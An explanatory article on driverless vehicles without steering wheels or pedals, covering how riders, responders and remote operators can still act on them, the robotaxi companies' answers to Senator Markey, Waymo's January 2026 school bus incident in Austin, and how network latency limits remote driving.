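# Vehicles Without Onboard Controls: Remote Operation, Automated Assistants and Human Override

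## What is taken away when a vehicle loses its onboard controls?

A vehicle without onboard controls is a road vehicle that carries people but gives them no steering wheel, pedals, gear selector or switches to drive it with. The best known are robotaxis, driverless cars that passengers book through a phone app. Amazon's subsidiary Zoox and the carmaker Tesla, both American companies, run robotaxis with no wheel or pedals on public roads. Other robotaxis keep a wheel and pedals that nobody touches during a ride. In both kinds, a passenger who wants to change what the car is doing normally has to press a button or call a support centre, and people outside have to contact the company or act on the car itself. A remote operator is anyone who supports or drives a vehicle from a distance. An override is any action by which a human replaces or cancels what the vehicle's software is doing.

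### The system that drives

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does all the driving under stated conditions, with no human driver. It steers, brakes, accelerates, monitors the road and responds to what happens there, while a rider or dispatcher chooses the destination. The stated conditions are called its operational design domain (ODD) and cover the places, speeds, weather and times in which the ADS is designed to drive. An ADS with an ODD of city streets in fair weather is not designed to drive on a flooded motorway, and it must detect when it is about to leave its ODD.

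SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from level 0 to level 5. At level 2 the system steers and controls speed while a person supervises it throughout. Fortune (2025) put the "full self-driving" option in Tesla's consumer cars at this level because the driver must stay alert and ready to take over at all times. A level 3 system drives by itself but may require a person to take over. At level 4 the automated driving system (ADS) needs no such person within its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it is designed to drive in. Level 5 would remove those limits. The Autopian describes level 4 as complete autonomy in a restricted, geofenced area, which is a fair shorthand, though weather and time of day can also limit an ODD. Levels 2 and 3 rely on a person who can take the wheel, so a car without a steering wheel has to operate at level 4 or above.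 Tesla's *Cybercab 2026+ Emergency Response Guide* (2026) accordingly lists the Cybercab, the company's two-seat robotaxi, as a level 4 vehicle.

At level 4, the minimal risk condition replaces the person. This is the stable state, usually a stop, that a vehicle tries to reach when it cannot or should not continue its trip. A stop at the kerb can qualify, and so can a stop in a traffic lane if the vehicle can get no further, although the two are very different for everyone else on the road.

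### Drive-by-wire

In a traditional car the steering wheel turns a column, the column moves the steering gear, and the front wheels follow. The brake pedal pushes fluid through pipes. Drive-by-wire replaces such links with electronics. A sensor measures how far the person has turned the wheel or pressed the pedal, a control unit reads the signal, and electric actuators move the road wheels or apply the brakes. In steer-by-wire no column connects the person to the road wheels at all. (Electric power steering is a different arrangement: a motor helps to turn the wheels, but the column stays.)

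When a control unit receives commands as electrical signals, those signals can come from a computer in the car or a radio message as well as from a driver. The unit can also override the steering wheel, because the wheel has no mechanical connection to the road wheels. This design gives up the mechanical backup that early by-wire cars kept, so designers duplicate sensors, processors, networks and actuators to keep steering and braking working if one part fails.

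Removing the onboard controls from a car like Tesla's Cybercab takes away a person's way of sending commands but leaves the motors that carry them out. Tesla built some test cars with a steer-by-wire wheel and electronic pedals on the left side. It lists extra cabling, extra supports for the column and a relocated airbag for these cars, but the remaining hazards for rescuers are the same as in the version without a wheel. Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, has said that the company can fit a wheel if regulators need one, according to McDee (2026), in *Tesla’s steering wheel-less Cybercab has a secret*.

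### Three degrees of removal

Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary with the largest American robotaxi fleet, fits sensors and computers to an existing car, the Jaguar I-Pace, and leaves its full driver controls in place, as McDee notes. Tesla's older robotaxi is a Model Y, which the company also sells to the public. Tesla's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan*, a document for police and firefighters, describes the car as having nobody in the driver's seat in autonomous mode. The ADS drives the car in normal service, but a company employee or a firefighter can also sit down and drive it away. Hogan writes in *Tesla Starts Testing Steering-Wheel-Free Cybercab On Austin Streets. Can It Match Waymo?* that both companies keep the wheel and pedals as a backup for that purpose. A passenger may also be able to reach the wheel, and Tesla's *Robotaxi Rider Rules* forbid any attempt to take control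 with it. A lockout, in which the software ignores the wheel and pedals while the ADS drives, is a stronger barrier than a rule. With a lockout, only people who can switch it off can drive the car.

A car may also have controls that its designers stow or disable. Baidu, the Chinese technology company, gave its Apollo RT6 robotaxi a detachable steering wheel, and McDee writes that Baidu kept the hardware for human intervention in testing and deployment. With the wheel off, a passenger cannot steer, but someone who has the wheel and permission to attach it can refit it and drive the car. McDee, in an opinionated trade article, does not say who carries the wheel or how long it takes to fit, which would matter if an RT6 were stuck across a junction.

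The Zoox robotaxi and the Cybercab have no conventional controls, so passengers cannot drive them. The Zoox vehicle has seats that face each other, and it can travel in either direction without turning round. The Cybercab has two seats and a large touchscreen. The ADS can move the car, and remote staff may also be able to, depending on the company's design. People on the street need the company's help. Tesla's *Cybercab Rescue Sheet* instructs responders to request control from Tesla's support centre, in uniform and ready to show identification to a camera on the car's door pillar. According to Gizmodo's *First Responders May Have to Push Tesla’s Cybercabs*, the preferred method in Tesla's manual for responders is for the company to move the car remotely. The manual also allows for "onboard vehicle controls" in some situations and, as a further resort, has responders push the car and turn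 its front tyres by hand. The car must have low-voltage power and be in neutral to be pushed, and Tesla warns that pushing it otherwise can overheat the motor.

Those onboard vehicle controls appear to be a joystick on the touchscreen. Jalopnik's *Instead Of A Steering Wheel, The Tesla Cybercab Uses An On-Screen Joystick* (2026) reports that two riders in Austin found it in September 2026, beside buttons to stop the car and sound the horn. Neither rider could make the car move. Both cars seemed to have come from a charging station, so staff may use the joystick to park at a charger. The Cybercab is therefore slightly closer to the RT6 than its advertising suggests, because it has a substitute for physical controls, though Tesla keeps it locked. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, worded its description with some care, writing that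 the cars lack "permanently attached, conventional manual controls", as quoted by WardsAuto.

### Where a person can still act

A person can try to change what a driverless vehicle does from inside it, from beside it or from a remote desk, and the powers available differ by location. Someone who advises the ADS gives it information or a suggestion while it continues driving, which is called remote assistance when done from a distance. Someone can also stop the vehicle, or release it to move again, with a single command, which is called remote intervention when done from a distance. Someone who drives the vehicle steers, brakes or accelerates in real time, and doing this from a distance is called remote driving. A company can grant any one of these powers without the others.

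A Cybercab rider has some control over the trip and can end it. According to Tesla's *Rider Guide* (2026), the rider can change the destination through the phone app and set the car moving with a "Start Ride" button. A "Pull Over" button and a physical Stop button between the ceiling lights both make the car look for a place at the side of the road, which may take longer on a highway. A rider in imminent danger can pull the door lever all the way up, and the car then ends the trip and stops in its lane as soon as it safely can. At high speed, it may pull over instead.

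Someone beside the car can ask Tesla to immobilise it. They can also block its path, wedge its wheels or open a door, which should make it park. Rescuers can disable it by cutting a cable loop under the bonnet. Tesla's staff can immobilise the car remotely and speak to the people in and around it. The Next Web's *Tesla starts testing its production Cybercab without steering wheel or pedals* (2026) reports that Tesla's remote operators also took control of Austin robotaxis at low speed and caused at least two crashes. Those crashes happened between July 2025 and April 2026, before the Cybercab carried the public, so they are evidence about Tesla's remote driving rather than the lack of a steering wheel. Companies differ in how much driving, if any, they let remote staff do.

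In an ordinary car, pressing the brake pedal slows the car whether or not it is wise to stop there. When someone presses the Cybercab's Stop button, the software chooses when and where to stop. The emergency lever unlatches the door mechanically, but the car still controls the stop. Without Tesla's help, the only actions that work regardless of the software are crude physical ones, such as wedging the wheels or cutting the loop, and these are mostly useful once the car is standing still. Passengers can therefore still request a stop, but they cannot brake when they choose or steer around anything.

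### Vehicles without controls on the road in late 2026

Zoox has carried the public in Las Vegas and San Francisco since 2025, at first for free. On 30 July 2026 NHTSA cleared it to charge fares, subject to state and local approval and a cap of 2,500 vehicles over two years, according to Funk and O'Neil (2026) in *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels*. Days later the company announced that paid rides in Las Vegas would start the following week (Reuters, 2026, *Amazon’s Zoox to start paid robotaxi rides in Vegas next week*). It added an airport service in September (Williams, 2026, *Zoox launches first airport robotaxi service in major milestone*). The Uber app may now send customers in Las Vegas a Zoox vehicle, but they cannot yet choose one directly, according to UA.News' *Zoox robotaxis become available in the Uber app in Las Vegas*, which relays a TechCrunch report.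 In San Francisco rides were still free in September, according to TechSpot's *Zoox is taking on Waymo in San Francisco with free rides* (2026).

Zoox began running its vehicles in Santa Monica on 19 November 2026, only for employees and their friends and families, and will open a waiting list for the public in 2027, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Zoox launches its first robotaxi rides in L.A. County* (2026). CBS News' *Zoox brings robotaxis to Atlanta, with public rides still to come* reports the same restriction in Atlanta, where an early rider programme is due in 2027. Zoox says it has had more than 1 million riders so far in the two cities where its service is open to the public.

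Tesla first tested a Cybercab without a steering wheel or pedals on public roads in June 2026, with a safety monitor in the right-hand seat. On 3 September it put dozens of the cars on the road in Austin, Texas (Condon, 2026, *A Storm of Cybercabs*). NHTSA responded by opening an audit of Tesla's claim that the car meets every federal safety standard, and said it would examine whether Tesla had treated some of the standards as inapplicable. The audit has not kept the cars off the road, and Dallas became the second Cybercab city on 19 November. *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas* (Kothari) reports that Tesla's other robotaxi cities still use the Model Y.

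Tesla has also begun to offer the car to private buyers, which no robotaxi operator had done with a vehicle of this kind. A limited group of invited customers near Austin can buy it for $29,990 plus a $299 monthly subscription for the driving software. Asianet Newsable reports strict rules against modifying or reselling it. Tesla is aiming for first deliveries in December, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026). Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said in the same week that a larger Model Y without wheel or pedals would come too, but gave no date. Hogan asked in June how a private owner would move a Cybercab with damaged cameras or faulty software, a problem that a fleet operator can solve with its own staff, and found no answer from Tesla.

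Most driverless vehicles in the United States still have onboard controls. Condon, citing a monitoring site, reported that Waymo had more than 4,000 robotaxis in 14 cities when the Cybercab launched in September. NHTSA's audit covers roughly 1,000 Cybercabs, a figure that counts all certified vehicles, whether or not they carry passengers.

### The case for removal and the case for keeping controls

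For manufacturers, a wheel and pedals take up space and add cost in a car that nobody will drive. Without them, Zoox can seat four people face to face, and Black Engineer's *Robotaxi Service Expansion* (2026) repeats the company's description of a vehicle built entirely around the passenger. Teslarati, a site friendly to Tesla, likens the Cybercab's cabin to a living room and quotes Musk's phrase "maximally efficient autonomous operation". Tesla expects a purpose-built robotaxi to be cheaper to produce and run than a converted consumer car, according to The Next Web, and has priced the Cybercab accordingly. Leaving out the controls also lets a company fully enforce a ban on passengers touching them, which would otherwise be difficult in a two-seat taxi, where someone would sit within reach of the wheel on every full ride. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, accepts part of this reasoning.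 He told Funk and O'Neil that an autonomous vehicle does not really need a steering wheel, and that the rules requiring such equipment date from decades when nobody imagined a car that drives itself.

Those who want to keep the controls argue first that people need them when the software fails. Austin's fire department has warned that a disabled Cybercab could block a street because responders would have no steering wheel to move it with, according to MarketScale's *Tesla's Cybercab is live in Austin*. McDee argues that a touchscreen is no substitute because a fault that freezes the car's computer may also disable the screen, and because dragging a finger across glass gives none of the feel people rely on to steer and brake. Peter Kurdock, general counsel of the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, told Funk and O'Neil that Zoox made promises without supporting data in its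 application to operate without standard controls. In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey cited by Condon, seven in ten American adults said they would be "not too" or "not at all" comfortable riding in a driverless car, and a Cybercab rider cannot take over in an emergency.

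## How does a remote instruction reach the vehicle, and can the vehicle refuse it?

In most driverless services, the person at the remote desk cannot steer the car. The automated driving system (ADS) sends that person a question and uses the answer as one more piece of information as it continues driving. In a letter to Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, the American driverless truck developer Aurora (2026) likened its remote staff to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. Markey had questioned seven autonomous vehicle companies about their remote operators in early 2026, and all seven assured him that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Three weeks before he wrote to them, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, had driven past a stopped school bus after acting on a wrong answer.

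### From a doubt to a manoeuvre

An exchange usually starts when the ADS meets something it cannot classify or finds no clear way forward, such as an unusual road closure or unfamiliar traffic controls at a pick-up point. Motional's letter to Markey describes a robotaxi that recognises such a situation, stops safely and sends a description of the scene and a proposed plan to the company's remote centre in Las Vegas. Most of Motional's exchanges take place while the vehicle is stationary or moving very slowly. Waymo's ADS also sends requests when it could confidently proceed, which the company regards as an extra safeguard.

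Waymo's software then matches each request with an available remote agent from a pool, choosing one certified for that type of task. The simplest tasks are checking whether a car is clean or occupied, and the harder ones include suggesting a path around an obstacle. Tesla's staff work through a queue of requests and cannot connect to a car whenever they like.

Raw sensor data is too large to send over a mobile network, so the vehicle compresses it and the operator's workstation unpacks it for display. Zoox shows its staff what the ADS detects and its planned next action. Motional's agents receive data from the outside cameras and sensors but cannot see or hear inside the cabin. The operator may pick an answer, approve the proposed plan or mark a few points on the screen for software to join into a path. The response goes back to the vehicle, where onboard equipment translates it into a form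 the ADS can use.

The ADS should then check the answer against the current scene. According to May Mobility's letter, its ADS can reject, adjust or delay a suggestion, and its network blocks expired commands and commands from anyone without authority. Waymo pointed Markey to a video in which a remote agent suggests a route and the car waits because a cyclist is about to cross that route. Once the road clears, the car backs up to make space, the agent proposes rejoining the road, and the car does so.

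Waymo says its agents respond to a request for advice within seconds on average. It also says that in the vast majority of cases, the automated driving system (ADS) resolves the situation before an agent replies. The agents' answers therefore matter mostly when the ADS cannot resolve the situation itself. If an exchange with a remote agent does not free a Motional vehicle, the vehicle stays in its minimal risk condition and the company may send someone to it.

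A collision can also start an exchange. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child in Santa Monica, California, and stopped in its lane. According to the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency investigating the collision, a remote agent in Novi, Michigan, called the emergency services and later directed the car to move to the kerb, where it waited for the police.

None of this helps if the ADS does not detect its own uncertainty, because a remote operator who receives no question usually has nothing to correct. Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, argues in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* (2025) that many robotaxi incidents happen because the car did not detect that it should request help. He gives the example of freshly poured concrete, which robotaxis from two companies drove into because the construction markings did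 not resemble their training data closely enough.

### Where the instruction enters the driving software

Companies use terms such as guidance, assistance and teleoperation loosely, and the operator's equipment does not reliably show what the operator is doing. In *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*, Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026) propose a clearer classification, based on whether the vehicle processes an instruction at the sense, plan or act stage of its driving software.

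| Stage | What the software does | What a remote operator might supply | Type of support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sense | Locates the vehicle, identifies objects and predicts where they will go | The information that an apparent obstacle is a shadow | Remote assistance |
| Plan | Chooses a behaviour such as waiting or overtaking, then a path and a speed | Approval of a proposed manoeuvre, or a different path | Remote assistance |
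| Act | Converts the plan into steering, acceleration and braking | Steering, accelerator and brake commands | Remote driving |

An operator can use the same steering wheel and pedals to assist a vehicle or to drive it. Suppose a car stops for a dark patch on the road, and the operator steers as if to drive straight over it. The operator is giving remote assistance if the vehicle uses that movement only as evidence that the patch is harmless, then plans and drives its own path, but is driving the car if the movement goes directly to the steering motor.

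Remote intervention fits this scheme less well. Shi and colleagues take the term from Wolf and others, who use it for releasing a vehicle to start or continue, ordering a safe stop, switching the ADS off, and sounding the horn. The 2026 framework has no separate stage for it and classifies one instance, an operator switching off a defective vehicle, as remote assistance. By the framework's test, a release or a safe-stop order enters at the plan stage, because the ADS still works out how to pull away or where to stop. An order to switch the ADS off is harder to place, since it ends the sensing and planning that would process it.

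The framework also shows where a vehicle can refuse an instruction. Information that enters at the sense or plan stage still passes through the rest of the software, which can verify it, plan again or override it. A remote driver's commands skip those stages, but designers can add a separate check. *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (Hans and Walter, 2025) describes shared control, in which an emergency braking system overrides a remote driver whose commands would cause a collision. Hans works for Vay, a company that sells remote driving, and so has an interest in presenting it well, but other engineers had developed shared control before this paper. A vehicle may therefore refuse a remote driver's command to accelerate into a wall but accept an assistant's mistaken description of a traffic light.

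An operator's advice can also weaken the vehicle's check on that advice. If an operator tells the ADS that an area is drivable where the ADS has detected an object, the ADS may disregard the object and drive on. Shi and colleagues warn that this can take the vehicle outside its operational design domain (ODD), where it can no longer avoid collisions reliably. They want the operator to watch continuously in that case, but consider watching optional within the ODD. German law requires the vehicle to verify each manoeuvre that a remote supervisor suggests and allows it to refuse one that might endanger somebody. The vehicle can do this only if the advice has not disabled its own detection of people and objects.

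### What the companies told Senator Markey

Senator Edward J. Markey's office sent 14 questions to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox on 3 February 2026, and later sent further enquiries. The companies replied in letters dated between 17 February and 26 March. On 31 March the office announced its findings, asked the federal safety regulator, NHTSA, to investigate, and said the senator was working on legislation (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). The findings rest on the companies' own answers, so they are good evidence of what each company claims for its design but weaker evidence of how the design performs.

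Waymo wrote that its agents advise the ADS and never drive, and that the ADS may use or reject what they send. It disclosed one tool that comes closer to driving. If a car has stopped partly in a traffic lane on a fast road, a specially trained agent in the United States can prompt it to move forward a short distance at 2 mph (about 3 km/h), at a fixed steering angle, until it is fully on the shoulder. As of February 2026, Waymo had used this only in training. Because the prompt sets the speed and steering angle, it leaves the ADS little to plan. Whether it counts as remote driving under the Shi framework depends on how the car processes it, and Waymo does not explain in its letter whether the ADS can refuse it.

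Tesla gives its staff the widest powers of the seven. They can advise the car, change its path or destination, move it a short way forwards or backwards, and restart its systems. When every other option has failed, they can drive it. According to Tesla's letter, an operator can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and only if the ADS grants access. The car first checks the connection quality and the health of its own systems. The operator can then drive at up to 10 mph (16 km/h), with limited acceleration. In this design, the car can refuse mainly at the handover. Tesla does not describe how the ADS would respond to a bad steering command after that.

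Tesla argues that remote driving saves time because an operator can move a car out of an awkward position without waiting for a firefighter or an employee. The argument is stronger for the Cybercab than for the Model Y robotaxis that Tesla ran when it wrote the letter, because the Cybercab has no steering wheel for someone at the scene to use. Remote driving also exposes the car to connection delays, and Tesla's crashes in Austin are relevant to that problem.

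Zoox's vehicle has no wheel or pedals either, but Zoox chose not to let its staff drive it remotely. Its remote operators, called TeleGuidance tacticians, monitor the fleet and wait for a request. They can then assess the scene or suggest a path, and the ADS decides whether and how to follow it. In its letter, Zoox described this check more fully than most companies did. It wrote that the vehicle would not act on guidance that conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk, even if the tactician is looking at out-of-date pictures or sound. If the vehicle rejects all the guidance it receives, neither the operator nor anyone on the street can drive it away.

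The other four companies also rule out remote driving, though they describe the limits slightly differently. May Mobility's staff have no access to the drive-by-wire system. Their approval can take a vehicle outside its pre-approved driving behaviour, but only after the ADS has validated the choice. Motional's agents may propose manoeuvres as specific as two successive lane changes to get past a blocked pick-up area, but the ADS will not proceed if it detects an object in the way. Nuro says it designed its ADS to override remote inputs that could create a risk. If an Aurora truck's request goes unanswered, the truck carries out a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as leaving the motorway.

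### The figures that all seven withheld

Senator Edward J. Markey asked companies how often remote sessions take place and what share of them change the vehicle's driving plan, but none gave him the figures, according to his office's report *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Waymo called them trade secrets. May Mobility argued that they change quickly, that companies measure them differently, and that they could mislead. Aurora replied only that the frequency varies. Motional gave no total but said that unusual stationary obstacles made up about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by 2026. That suggests its software has improved at driving around such obstacles, but the total number of interactions could have risen or fallen.

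Other figures in Waymo's letter give a rough upper limit on the time its agents spend per trip. The company had about 70 agents on duty at any moment and provided more than 400,000 paid trips a week. If every agent had worked every minute of every shift, each trip would have received less than two minutes of human attention on average. Since an exchange usually lasts seconds, agents could have handled several requests on every trip, or very few, within that limit.

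Markey's office believes frequent human help would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy. The public has reason to want to know how often cars request help, but a low figure would not prove that a service is safe. Koopman points out that pressure to reduce requests can discourage a company from having its cars request help when they need it. A car that sends many requests and waits for the answers may be safer than one that sends few because it does not detect its own errors.

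To judge safety, it would be more useful to know how often remote operators give a wrong answer and how often the ADS catches it, but none of the letters includes either figure. Markey therefore received the assurance that a vehicle rejects dangerous advice without any count of how often this had happened. He also asked for every crash or near miss in which remote assistance had played a part. Waymo and May Mobility declined to give details in letters that might become public, and Motional said it had had no such incidents. Zoox referred him to its federal crash reports, which would not normally cover a wrong answer that led to no crash.

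### Is a remote assistant a driver?

Koopman thinks that the industry's vocabulary hides what remote staff do, and that all remote assistance that involves moving the vehicle should probably count as driving, at least with current systems. In his main example, from San Francisco, a remote assistant told a Waymo car that a red light was green. The car entered the junction and had a mishap with a crossing vehicle that had the right of way, but nobody was seriously injured. Koopman observes that we would normally hold whoever decided to enter on red responsible as the driver, which suggests to him that the assistant was driving.

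The companies reply that the ADS performs the entire driving task and remains responsible for every manoeuvre. Waymo adds that its agents do not watch cars and wait to intervene, and that collision avoidance never depends on them. In 2025, Waymo hired TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification organisation, to audit the programme. The auditors visited a remote centre for several days, reviewed training and practice, and confirmed that the work met an industry consortium's definition of remote assistance rather than remote driving, which supports Waymo's classification. As Waymo describes it, the audit did not measure how often the ADS rejects a wrong answer.

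Some of the disagreement comes from the standard definitions. SAE International counts recognising and classifying objects as part of the driving task, and it defines remote driving as performing part or all of that task in real time. Someone who tells a car that a light is green has classified an object for it, and that sounds like part of driving. But SAE has a separate category for information or advice that helps an ADS continue its trip, and the companies place their remote staff in it. Their staff would also fall there under the framework of Shi and colleagues, because the person's answer enters at the sense stage and the ADS still moves the car.

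So a remote assistant can make the decisive judgement without touching the controls. Koopman is right that a person whose one-word answer can send a car through a red light does safety-critical work, and that the company needs to train, equip and supervise that person accordingly. His broader claim, that anyone whose input directly causes a mishap is a driver, goes too far because it could include an engineer who mislabels a lane on a digital map. He also warns against blaming assistants for every crash, and describes them as semi-disposable workers who may live outside the jurisdiction where the crash happened. If a single wrong click can put a car in front of crossing traffic, the company that designed the system must also take responsibility.

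### The school bus in Austin

The best-documented test of the companies' assurance took place at about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026. A school bus had stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a bus showing these signals. The road has two through lanes in each direction and no central divider, and the weather was clear and dry. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes what happened next, mostly from video.

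An empty Waymo car approached from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent its remote assistance centre the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed in the lane to the right of the Waymo. A remote agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car set off and passed the bus while its stop arms were still out, and a car behind it did the same. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers, and none crashed.

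The NTSB marks these facts as preliminary and has not determined the probable cause. It has not explained why the agent answered as they did, what the images showed, or how the reply affected the ADS's decision. Markey's office cited the case as a reason to doubt the companies' assurances, and asked whether the agent held an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered old information. The agent was in Michigan, so Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines, which the same report criticises, does not explain this error, but the questions about the licence and the connection remain open.

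Even so, the sequence shows that the safeguard can fail. The car had stopped, as the law required, but it then received an incorrect answer, the ADS did not reject it, and the car broke the law. The incident disproves any broad claim that the vehicle will ignore dangerous advice. It is consistent with Waymo's more careful statement that the ADS may reject a suggestion if it deems this appropriate, but that statement gives little assurance that a child crossing the road to a bus will be safe.

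The case does not contradict the narrower claim about collisions. If the lane ahead was empty, a check for people and objects in the car's path would have found no reason to stop. In Waymo's video, the sensors could detect the cyclist and the software could predict what the cyclist would do. A school bus signal, however, prohibits driving through space that may be clear, so that a child who has not yet appeared can cross safely. An ADS can be very good at avoiding whatever it detects and still depend on a person to tell it that the prohibition applies.

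Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports that federal investigators are examining a similar event, in which a Waymo car passed another Austin school bus on 25 March. In November, NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether a December 2025 software recall had fixed the problem. According to *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, most of the violations occurred after Waymo said the fix was in place. Waymo told Reuters that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

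NHTSA says the defect could cause cars to pass a school bus after first slowing or stopping. That matches what the car did on 12 January, but the published facts do not show how many of the other violations also involved a remote agent's answer. This matters for the repair because better bus detection would reduce the number of questions to agents and give the ADS stronger grounds for rejecting a bad answer, but would not make the agents' answers more accurate. Waymo's citation figure also depends on someone recording the violations. Koopman notes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that most reports came from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras, while those from Atlanta relied on people who happened to see a car pass.

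Koopman expected the NTSB's final report 12 to 24 months after the investigation opened, so in 2027 at the earliest. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026) mentions the NTSB's investigation but no conclusions from it. The report's recommendations will not bind Waymo or NHTSA.

### Why a wrong answer gets through

A vehicle requests help because its software has too little confidence in its reading of the scene, but that reading is also the main thing it could check the reply against. If the ADS had been certain that the bus signals were active, it would have had a strong reason to reject the answer "No", but it would not have needed to ask.

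A small calculation shows the difficulty. Suppose that the ADS gives even odds to the signals being active, and that remote agents answer this kind of question correctly 99 times in 100. (Both figures are invented for the example.) The rule for updating the odds is:

odds after the answer = odds before × (chance of "No" if the signals are active ÷ chance of "No" if they are not)

The odds start at 1, and the fraction is 0.01 ÷ 0.99, or 1/99. After the agent says "No", the probability that the signals are active falls from 50% to 1%. If the ADS had started with a probability of 90%, the same answer would have reduced it to about 8%. When the designers place more trust in the human, a single reply can outweigh stronger evidence from the cameras.

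Whether a 1% probability is low enough for the car to go depends on how bad each mistake would be. If passing an active school bus is 1,000 times as bad as waiting unnecessarily, the car should move only when the probability is below about 0.1%, so at 1% it should wait. A second "No" from another agent would reduce the probability to about 0.01% and allow the car to go, but only if the two agents' errors are independent. Two people looking at the same dark or badly framed picture may well make the same mistake.

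A system that treats the human's reply as fact skips this weighing. Hans and Walter describe remote assistance in robotaxis as a design in which the operator's input replaces the input from perception, while the rest of the software runs as before. They count this as an advantage because it makes remote assistance easy to add to an existing ADS. The drawback is that if the operator is wrong, the later stages plan a smooth, collision-free drive based on the wrong input. Waymo has not said publicly how much weight its software gave to the agent's answer in Austin.

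Remote assistance is often useful because it corrects the ADS's sensors, so designers cannot solve the problem by making the ADS reject every answer that contradicts them. A car that mistook a shadow for an obstacle and could not be overruled would stand in the road until an employee arrived. The vehicle has to accept a human's answer that the shadow does not matter, but resist the same answer about the bus. One way to separate the two cases is by what happens if the human is wrong. A mistake about a flat shadow may show up as the car creeps forward and its sensors get a better view, while a mistake about a stop signal may not show up until a child steps out.

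### Better questions and safer defaults

The question in Austin covered both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. A "no" could mean that it was another type of vehicle, that it was a school bus with its lights off, or that the agent could not see any lights. Separate questions about the vehicle type, lights and stop arms would help the ADS distinguish these cases and compare each reply with its own detections. If the agent confirmed a school bus but reported no extended stop arm, and the cameras still showed something like one, the car would have a specific contradiction to act on. The agent also needs a "cannot tell" option, which should keep the car where it is. These are design suggestions, and the NTSB has not said whether the wording contributed to the error.

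It also matters which answer sets the car moving. In Austin, the agent only had to answer "no". It would be safer to let the car pass only after the agent confirms that the lights are off and the arms are folded in, perhaps by marking them on the image. A hasty or accidental click would then be more likely to leave the car waiting. Similarly, one agent could keep the car stopped, but releasing it past a possible school bus could require two. Waymo measures its agents on handling time as well as correctness, and it would be sensible to give speed very little weight for questions like this one.

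A vehicle also needs a rule for when nobody answers its request. An Aurora truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway. Waymo's ADS keeps making its own decisions while it waits, which is why it resolves most of its requests without an agent. That works well when the request is about a parked van, but if the vehicle ahead might be a school bus, the default should be to stay stopped until its signals are clearly off or a person confirms that they are.

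Such rules cause delays, and they require more staff if many cars send questions at once. A car waiting behind a school bus loses perhaps a minute, but one that waits for a second opinion on a railway crossing or in front of a fire engine may create a worse danger than the one it is trying to avoid. The default therefore has to depend on where the vehicle has stopped as well as what it has detected. Motional and May Mobility let their staff approve a plan that the vehicle proposes, which saves the operator from drawing a path but also makes agreement the easiest response. If the plan involves passing a stopped bus, the operator should have to look for the bus's signals before the approve button appears.

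## Can a remote human react in time?

A remote operator sees the road after a slight delay, and the operator's commands take more time to reach the vehicle. Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb in front of a remotely driven car. Once the video reaches the operator's screen, the operator has to notice the pedestrian, understand that the two paths will cross, and decide to brake. The command then travels back over the network, and the brakes take a moment to respond. A driver in the car goes through the same mental steps, but sees the pedestrian at once and has a pedal that acts almost immediately.

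Latency is the delay between an event at the vehicle and its display to the operator, or between a command and its arrival. Some published figures cover one direction and others the round trip, so they are easy to misread. In *Driving Through the Network*, Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer (2026) cite American city driving tests in which a 4G connection averaged 82 ms of latency, and an OECD study that recorded values of up to 358 ms in the United States. They also cite remote-driving software from their own university, the Technical University of Munich, that takes 150 to 200 ms to get a picture from the camera to the screen over 4G. Using 4G added only 36 ms compared with a wired local network. Much of the delay therefore comes from processing and displaying the video, and a faster network would not remove it.

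The vehicle also adds delay. In a road test described in *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025), the car took up to 750 ms to carry out a steering command, mostly because of its control system and steering mechanism. The researchers considered their system safe only below 20 km/h, a judgement based on about 250 seconds of recorded steering rather than on tests of emergency stops.

### Delay measured in metres

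A vehicle keeps moving throughout this sequence, so each delay lengthens the stop:

stopping distance = speed × (image delay + human reaction time + command delay + vehicle response time) + speed² ÷ (2 × braking deceleration)

At 50 km/h, a car covers 13.9 m each second. A latency of 250 ms in each direction delays braking by half a second, which adds about 7 m to the stopping distance. At 10 mph (16 km/h), the same latency adds about 2.2 m.

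A car braking at 7 m/s², which is firm braking on a dry road, needs about 14 m to stop from 50 km/h once the brakes act. If a driver on board could stop just short of the pedestrian, a remote driver with equally quick reactions would start braking 7 m later because of latency and hit the pedestrian at about 35 km/h. At 10 mph the car needs only 1.4 m to stop, which is less than the distance it travels during the latency, so it would reach the pedestrian before the brakes acted.

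Low speed makes that collision much less violent, though it does not prevent it. A car at 10 mph has about a tenth of the energy it has at 50 km/h. Low speed also lets the operator keep enough clear road ahead to allow for the delay. This is a good reason for Tesla's 10 mph limit on remote driving. At 2 mph, the speed of Waymo's tool for moving a stranded car onto the shoulder, the car travels 45 cm during half a second of delay.

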